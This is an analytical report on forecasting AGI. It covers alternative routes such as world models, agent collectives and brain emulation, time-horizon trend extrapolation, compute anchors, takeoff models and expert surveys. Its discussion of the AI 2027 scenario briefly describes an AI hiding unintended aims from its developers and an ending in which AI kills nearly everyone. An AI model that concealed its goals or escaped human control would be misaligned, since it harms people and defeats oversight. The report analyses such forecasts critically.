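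In two laboratories absent from the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival model trained on far more robot data succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials on the same tasks. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that predicted video frames. These are good results for so little robot data, but people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal. On a test of intuitive physics that Meta released at the same time, video models scored close to chance, while people scored almost perfectly.

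Follow-up work has improved the method and reduced the compute it needs. V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) raised the success rate at grasping by about 20 percentage points, and LeWorldModel (2026) learned simple simulated control tasks with only 15 million parameters. Pixel prediction has also done better than LeCun's argument suggests. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that stay largely consistent while a user walks through them for a few minutes, but generating plausible video doesn't show that a system can use its predictions to plan.

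The distance from these demonstrations to AGI is hard to quantify because JEPA systems and language models have almost no tests in common. V-JEPA 2 plans robot arm movements that last seconds, and it needs an attached language model to answer questions about a video. So the evidence supports JEPA as a promising component for robots and perception, but gives much less support to the claim that JEPA could replace language models at mathematics, programming or office work.

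### Learning after deployment

Many researchers consider continual learning one of the missing ingredients for advanced AI. A system with this ability would keep learning from its work after release, as an employee does on the job.

The obvious way to teach a model new material is to keep adjusting its parameters, but those parameters also hold what it already knows, so the training can erase old knowledge. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it in 2025. After they taught a model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned them equally well and its score fell by 11%.

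In SEAL, another 2025 experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. But as it learned more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

An 11% loss may be acceptable once, but a model that lost 11% of its remaining score in each of ten updates would keep only about 31% of the original. Real losses might not compound like this, but a test that lasts one round can't show whether they do. Neither experiment came close to what an employer would want, which is months of learning on the job with no loss of general ability. A model that changes with use would also need repeated safety testing, because results from before its release would no longer describe it.

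Developers meanwhile let models keep notes in files. This works for facts and instructions, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a better record of past steps can help. Whether notes can replace skill is less clear. A person can't learn the violin by writing down what went wrong at each lesson, but many office jobs may depend more on knowing the client's preferences than on skills that take practice. Whether continual learning is a missing component therefore depends on the definition of AGI.

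### Abilities that once seemed to need a new paradigm

Evidence that current systems lack an ability can't show that neural networks will never have it, yet sceptics often draw that conclusion.

In an early example from 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer neural networks cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They also suspected, wrongly, that networks with more layers would be no more useful.

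A more recent case is combining familiar words in new ways. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks could not do this reliably. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and on the word "jump" by itself, then tested them on "jump twice" and similar combinations. The networks got about 1% right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small exercises in which words kept changing their meanings. It got more than 99% right on the "jump" test, but it failed completely on commands that required longer action sequences than any in its training.

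LeCun also made a prediction of this kind in a 2022 interview, when he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon saying correctly that the object would move. They also answer correctly when the question is reworded to involve trays and trolleys, which weakens the possible defence that they learned the answer from discussions of his example.

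Like the example of Tsiolkovsky's rocket, these few well-remembered cases can't give a success rate, but they weaken any argument that infers a permanent limit from a present failure. They give less support to the view that scaling alone is enough. The 2023 transformer succeeded because of a new training method, and today's reasoning models needed large-scale reinforcement learning. On the psychometric test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 at mathematics but no better at storing new memories. The record is consistent with neural networks reaching AGI through several more changes as large as those two in training, but nobody can predict when they would come.

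### Collectives of agents

Agents that work as a group can check one another's results and try several approaches at once, but they also have to spend effort on communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured both effects at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joins together
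- a centralised team, in which one agent assigns the work and combines the results
- a decentralised team, in which agents debate and try to agree
- a hybrid, with a central agent and some direct contact between the others

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so that a team couldn't win merely by using more computation.

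| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% |

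The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, because large gains and large losses offset each other. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. Making an object in the video game Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used its budget on messages. Independent agents did worst at planning, with a success rate of 17%.

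Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That makes sense, because there are fewer failures left to fix, but the exact threshold is doubtful. On the office tasks, single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did better. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. How well a task divides has a much larger effect, which is also easier to explain.

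Larger teams brought diminishing returns. Kim's group varied the number of agents from one to nine for two of Google's models, and the weaker model did best with seven. The total number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists several other studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew, and attributes this to duplicated work, too little diversity and coordination overhead. Mixing models might add diversity. Kim's group tried 13 mixed teams, and the centralised ones scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones gained 2 points.

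None of this refutes the idea of a superintelligent collective. The fixed budget was tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, and someone who predicts that millions of agents will outperform humanity also expects them to have far more computation. Nobody would have a thousand agents all talk to each other, either. No company works that way, and hierarchies and markets exist partly to avoid it.

But the positive results don't show collective superintelligence. Raising success at entry-level financial analysis from 35% to 63% is useful, though a single more capable model could do the same. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Nine agents working on a task that one analyst can finish are very far from that, and Kim's team leaves open whether much larger groups would specialise usefully or be overwhelmed by messages.

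A more relevant experiment would give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents a problem that research communities have failed to solve, with a fixed budget per agent. It would then compare each group with a single agent that has the group's entire budget. If the groups' advantage grew with their size, the collective route would have the start of a trend. If the single agent did as well as the groups, the gains would come from computation and would be evidence for the scaling route instead.

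### Brain emulation

The best-known plan for emulating a brain is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Technicians would first scan a preserved brain at high resolution, usually after cutting it into very thin slices. Software would then trace each nerve cell in the images, find its synapses and estimate how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would simulate the resulting network, along with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

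*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews what has happened since. It adds a task that the three stages don't make explicit: recording the activity of living brains, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one cell affects another. It also keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

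Mapping has become much cheaper. The first connectome, or complete wiring diagram, mapped a tiny worm in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The last column below applies that price to every animal, which understates the cost for mammals because their neurons are larger and harder to trace.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Cost at $100 per neuron |
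|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brain | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Under 0.0001%, mostly unchecked | $8.6 trillion |

To map a human brain for about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to roughly one cent per neuron, another factor of 10,000. Since 1986 it has fallen by a factor of 165, which means it halved about every five years. At that pace the remaining fall would take about 70 years. This figure extrapolates from a few projects on different animals, and AI has recently sped up the tracing, so it isn't a forecast. Human proofreading is still slow, though, and took 33 person-years for the fly connectome.

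The most impressive demonstration comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 review, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,400 fly neurons and their 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They took the connections from the map and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They then activated taste or touch-sensitive neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

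The model has only one fitted number, so fine-tuning can't explain that success, and the wiring evidently contains much of what matters for these circuits. But these circuits are among the best understood in the fly. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, it has no body, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that alter a fly's behaviour over minutes or hours. It is still some way from a faithful emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' strict terminology.

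Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a map of a brain's wiring is not enough to model it fully. Researchers have had the worm's connectome for almost 40 years, but models still reproduce only basic behaviour such as crawling and moving towards food. When one group stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, because some neurons influence others through chemicals released outside the synapses.

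The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of its long output fibres. Researchers also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, which makes the piece valuable for learning how structure relates to activity. Nobody has recorded more than about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once, and light scatters too much in deep tissue for present methods to reach the rest. Anyone emulating a mammalian brain would therefore have to infer most of its neurons' behaviour from their structure, which no one can yet do reliably even for the worm.

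Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain exist, but they test whether computers can run a model that large. One of them, the Digital Twin Brain, ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its connections came from brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres wide, each containing a vast number of cells. The simulation shows that hardware is no longer the main obstacle, in line with estimates of the brain's computing power, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a copied brain would think.

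Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the review's estimate, so more money could speed it up considerably. Even so, scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

### How much each route has shown

| Route | Largest relevant demonstration | Distance to the goal | What a claimant still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
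| New learning methods | A robot arm that plans movements of a few seconds; one round of learning with an 11% loss | No shared measure | That the methods extend to abstract work and combine with what language models already do |
| Collectives | Up to nine agents on short tasks | From a task for one analyst to outperforming large human organisations | That gains keep growing in large groups and exceed what the same computation gives one agent |
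| Brain emulation | A model of 127,400 fly neurons, most of the brain, checked against experiments on two well-studied circuits | A factor of about 675,000 in neurons | That researchers can infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and that costs fall about 10,000-fold |

Brain emulation is the route most likely to produce intelligence if it is completed, since an accurate copy of an intelligent brain would be intelligent. But it also has the most work left to do, and most of that work is slow and physical. Very little evidence supports the claim that it will produce the first AGI within a decade.

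Collectives are at the opposite extreme, because anyone can build one today from existing models, and the components already work together. But nobody has shown the one thing the route needs, which is a group that achieves something its best member could not achieve with the same resources. Large experiments are affordable, so this could change within months.

New learning methods are the hardest to judge. A good idea could spread through the industry in a year, as transformers did, or researchers could go on reducing how much models forget by a few points at a time. An assessor can't derive a probability from the demonstrations, but can say in advance which result would raise it. For continual learning, a strong candidate for that result is a model that works in one company for six months, improves at the job each month, and scores no lower on the tests it passed at release.

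## Turning a route into a date or a scenario

Scaling and automated research both have measured trends, so a forecaster can try to turn either into a date. The simplest method is to extend one trend until it reaches a target. More elaborate methods are to simulate how compute, algorithms and automated research affect one another, or to write a month-by-month scenario.

### Extending the time horizon trend

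Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any target is:

> days needed = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time in days

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so month-long tasks at 50% reliability are at most about 3.4 doublings away. The model's 80% horizon was only about 3.1 hours, so month-long tasks at 80% reliability are about 5.8 doublings away.

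| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Days to reach 167 hours at 50% success | Days at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 300 | 510 |
| 122 days | A round four months, which many forecasters use | 410 | 700 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 665 | 1,130 |

Counted from April 2026, the dates in the 50% column run from January 2027 to January 2028, and those in the 80% column from August 2027 to May 2029. An employer who wants to hand over a month's work would care more about the 80% dates.

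The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Combining the high end with the fastest doubling time gives 140 days, and combining the low end with the slowest gives 840, so the target date could fall between August 2026 and July 2028. August 2026 has already passed, but METR's tasks at the time could not have detected a month-long horizon.

Choosing the doubling time takes judgement. For models released since 2023, METR estimated 165 days on its old tasks and 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on its new ones. It gave no interval for the 89-day figure. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

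*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The target, a month of real work, stays fixed, so a shift of that size adds or removes 1.2 doublings, which is 106 days at the fastest rate and 236 at the slowest.

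There is also some reason to distrust the 89-day rate. Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and leading models passed through that range in 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May and o1 reached 40 minutes in December, so the horizon doubled roughly every 70 days. From o1 to Mythos Preview, it doubled about every 105 days. The 105-day figure rests on two models and treats Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16, but it covers the range where further progress has to happen.

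People who extended this trend have so far mostly underestimated progress. METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at seven months, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. At seven months per doubling, the best model of spring 2026 would have had a horizon of three to four hours, and month-long tasks would arrive around August 2029.

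Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

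A record of underestimates doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early part. Fitting one to that part alone is nearly useless for finding the ceiling, because tiny changes in the data shift the estimated ceiling enormously.

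### Why a month-long horizon would not establish AGI

A model with a 167-hour time horizon would complete about half of the well-specified, mostly software-related tasks that take a capable newcomer a month. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people were wrong to read METR's chart as confirmation of AGI within five years, because it showed little about AGI. The article also took the chart as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Its criticism of the AGI reading still holds, but its case against those forecasts is weaker now because time horizons have doubled faster than every seven months.

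The target date also changes when the tasks come from real work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At that rate, agents would reach month-long tasks around mid-2029.

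This is a very rough calculation from four percentages, and OpenAI's employees choose what to give the agents. Still, switching from METR's tasks to one company's ordinary research delays the date by one and a half to two and a half years. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

AGI would also have to handle the weak areas. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in choosing a new research direction is both. Reinforcement learning may therefore work poorly on the same abilities that the trend leaves out.

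### Biological anchors

Before time horizons existed, the most influential forecasts were based on compute. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, using only the algorithms of 2020. She couldn't measure this directly, so she used biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other estimates fell between these, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They varied with how long the network had to act before getting feedback on whether it had succeeded.

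Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected when a developer could afford the required compute. Leaving out the weighting, the calculation is:

> years needed = log(compute required ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The next table starts from the largest training run of 2020, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The slow rate assumes that hardware and algorithms each become twice as good every two and a half years and that spending doubles every two years, close to Cotra's long-run assumptions. The fast rate multiplies the recent growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms that Genewein and colleagues use.

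| Compute required, with 2020 algorithms | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 11.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2039 | 2027 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2047 | 2030 |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | 2055 | 2033 |

The growth rate matters more than a thousandfold error in the requirement. Such an error shifts the date by nearly eight years at the slow rate and less than three at the fast one. Growing from Cotra's smallest anchor to her largest takes 43 years at the slow rate.

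Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses with newer trend data give central estimates around 2030. The original forecast therefore had inputs growing much too slowly, because developers spent more and improved their algorithms faster than she had assumed.

The anchors are harder to grade. The largest known training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times the brain's lifetime total. The models of 2025 did not transform the economy, so the simplest anchor, the lifetime total, was far too low, as Cotra had expected when she gave it little weight. It is still unclear whether the other anchors are right. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated the assumed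 link between brain-sized compute and AGI.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's calculation treats growth in compute and algorithms as independent of what AI can do. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that includes AI's contribution to research. At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, and from that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Automating those tasks adds to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute for the next step.

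The model's most distinctive output is the time AI takes to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Davidson's central estimate was about three years. The estimate depends strongly on what he called the effective compute gap, which is how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. If the factor is 10,000 and effective compute grows 11.25 times a year without help from AI, the transition takes 3.8 years. If help from AI doubles the average growth rate on a logarithmic scale, it takes 1.9 years. A factor of 100 would halve both figures.

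Nobody has measured that gap, and there is no reason to expect AI to master tasks in an order that makes it easy to estimate. A few tasks that are hard to automate could widen it by several factors of ten. Sarma and colleagues say that the model's output depends mostly on assumptions about how much research AI automates and how fast. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

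The full transition hasn't happened, so we can test only the beginning of Davidson's account. His model implies that AI will noticeably speed up AI progress well before it can do all the research. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

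That agrees with the early part of the model. But the evidence comes from one company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that statement, which matters most for estimating a date.

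### AI 2027 as a chain of steps

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

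Its steps have very different kinds of support. In the table, an "observed" step is one that somebody had already seen or measured, and an "extrapolated" step extends a measured trend. A "modelled" step is calculated from equations whose inputs may be guesses, and an "assumed" step is one the writers chose.

| Step | Date in the story | Basis in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents handle some coding and office tasks but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | Observed |
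| New data centres allow training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP | 2026 | Extrapolated from growth in compute and investment |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Coding ability extrapolated, its effect on research assumed |
| China steals OpenBrain's best model | February 2027 | Assumed |
| AI does all coding better than the best programmers | March 2027 | Modelled from time horizons |
| AI takes over research and reaches superintelligence | By December 2027 | Modelled, with most inputs taken from the writers' judgement |
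| An AI hides aims that its developers did not intend, and a small committee decides whether to slow down | Autumn 2027 | Assumed |

The scenario becomes less certain as it goes on, as forecasts normally do, but it describes the theft of the model and the committee's vote in as much detail as the data centres. The accompanying research papers included more of the uncertainty than the story could. Kokotajlo's own median for the arrival of AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and some of his co-authors expected it later.

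### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The date of March 2027 drew the most detailed technical criticism. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model, aimed especially at a version in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In this version each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, the total time for n doublings is:

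> T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10 × T. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, just as Solomonoff's computers became infinitely fast within four years.

Suppose the target is a month-long task. The accelerating curve reaches it in 28 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes and in 36 months from 15 seconds, so a horizon sixty times shorter would delay the result by only eight months. With steady doubling, the same change would add 27 months. A forecast that hardly depends on what AI can do now gets most of its date from the shape of the curve. titotal also objected that this shape fitted earlier measurements poorly, and in METR's comparison of curves, a hyperbola fitted poorly too.

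Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timeline model, accepted several of the specific faults, and the team made corrections. He defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that people can work on projects of almost any length, given time, so an AI that matched them would have a practically infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so on his argument the horizon's growth would have to become faster than exponential at some stage.

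Lifland's argument is sound, but it shows only that acceleration would have to come before AI matches people at tasks of every length. It gives no reason to think that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, rather than 2% less. He also said that the scenario's dates had never been based on the model alone. That is a fair defence of the writers, but it means the model is not independent support for the date.

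In December 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new model that combined timelines with takeoff. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because it assumed less help from partly automated research.

Kokotajlo's group also compared its scenario with what had happened. It first found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later found it was about 75%. If the rest of the scenario unfolded at the same pace, its dates would move as follows.

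| Milestone | In the scenario | At 65% of the pace | At 75% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding | March 2027 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | May 2029 | October 2028 |

Events have taken only about a third to a half longer than the scenario predicted, which is a good result for a forecast that many readers dismissed as fantasy. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and they could grade only the early ones, most of which extended existing trends. Success on those is weak evidence about whether an AI would take over research within months of mastering code.

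METR's report on Anthropic then changed many forecasters' minds. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the AI Futures Project's latest update and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. In under a year, the AI Futures Project's central date moved years later and then most of the way back. Most of that movement came from revised views about how much AI speeds up research, the input with the least public evidence.

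In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz describes the speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. This can be consistent with a pace of 75%, because the grading mostly compares levels, such as a benchmark score on a certain date, while the METR figure is a rate of growth. Progress can be behind the scenario's schedule and still be faster than the schedule requires.

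The two rates are not directly comparable, because the scenario's multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, whereas METR's covers everything that raises the index. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth and compute supplies the other half at an unchanged rate, a 1.9-fold rise in the total requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. The scenario has a threefold speed-up in January 2027, so by this estimate Anthropic was a little ahead. If the true overall figure is 1.5, at the bottom of METR's interval, the algorithmic multiplier is 2 and the lead is smaller.

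### AI as Normal Technology under the same test

The best-known opposing scenario, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing new methods, building products, deciding to use them and reorganising work around them as separate stages. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and better methods don't remove the limits on the others.

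Much of the essay rests on observation. Factories did take decades to benefit from electric motors, and hospitals and banks do adopt AI cautiously where errors can have serious consequences. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolate from such cases to more capable AI. They assume that this AI won't remove the bottlenecks, for instance by handling the reorganisation, and that people can keep it under control with fairly ordinary safeguards. They offer no quantitative model. Their forecast of "decades" is also hard to score, since a critic would have to wait until the 2040s to prove it wrong.

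Slow adoption is a weak reason to doubt automated AI research, because the companies that build the tools are also their most eager users. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's use of AI, valued at the prices outside customers pay, reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% in one month. Regulators and cautious managers are not holding back this use. To reject the middle of *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor need to point to limits on the research itself, such as scarce compute for experiments or results that nobody can check quickly.

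The essay's argument is stronger outside the laboratory. *AI 2027* has superintelligent systems direct the building of robot factories within about a year, but permits, supply chains and construction are the kind of bottlenecks the essay describes. Both scenarios could therefore be partly right, with research advancing as fast as in *AI 2027* and hospitals changing as slowly as in the essay.

### The probability of a long story

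A story made of several steps can't be more probable than its least probable step. If a scenario has five independent steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole has a probability of:

> 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely as it gains detail, because each detail makes it easier to see how one event leads to the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

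Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. If he had survived four stages, he was a stronger candidate than he had looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Any event can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and ignoring how success at the earlier ones raises the chance of success at the later ones.

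The steps in an AI scenario are connected in the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of five steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has only a 20% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 62%, nearly twice the earlier figure of 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together depending on how easy AI research is to automate. If success at one step made the others less likely, the total could instead fall below 33%. A forecaster should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

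Defenders of short timelines also reply that several routes can lead to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of success, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. The routes to advanced AI are not fully independent, since a chip shortage or a treaty halting large training runs would set most of them back at once. The chance that at least one of three such routes succeeds would therefore be between 33% and 70%.

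Many details in a scenario are also optional. If China failed to steal a model in February 2027, *AI 2027* would be wrong as an exact prediction, but OpenBrain could still automate its research. If a reader gives the theft a 50% chance and thinks it makes no difference to the research, removing it doubles the scenario's probability. The step from superhuman coding to automated research can't be removed, because the scenario has no other path to superintelligence.

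## Weighing expert opinion and past predictions

Forecasters rely on their own judgement or that of experts for inputs nobody can yet measure, such as how quickly AI would take over research once it could write all the code. A survey of experts shows what informed people believe and how widely they disagree, but it can't show that a route to advanced AI works. Whether a technology works doesn't depend on expert opinion, just as the exhaust speed of liquid hydrogen didn't depend on what engineers believed in 1903.

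Expert opinion adds most to an assessment when respondents know things that aren't public, such as the results of unpublished training runs, and little when they rely on the same charts as everyone else. If an analyst extends METR's trend to 2029 and experts also say 2029, the experts may have based their answer on the same trend, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

### AI Impacts' surveys

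The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports those of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published a fourth in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

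One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both tell respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. These are the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance:

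| Answers from | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The dates in the last column should be no later than those in the third, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every job. Yet in 2023 the date in the last column was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and the job they thought would be automated last, and thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

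A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents were asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked how likely this was within a fixed period, such as 20 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

The published medians also depend on the statistical method. AI Impacts collects three year-and-probability pairs from each person, fits a smooth curve to them, and averages everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. The same survey therefore yields three different dates, 2047, 2073 and 2116.

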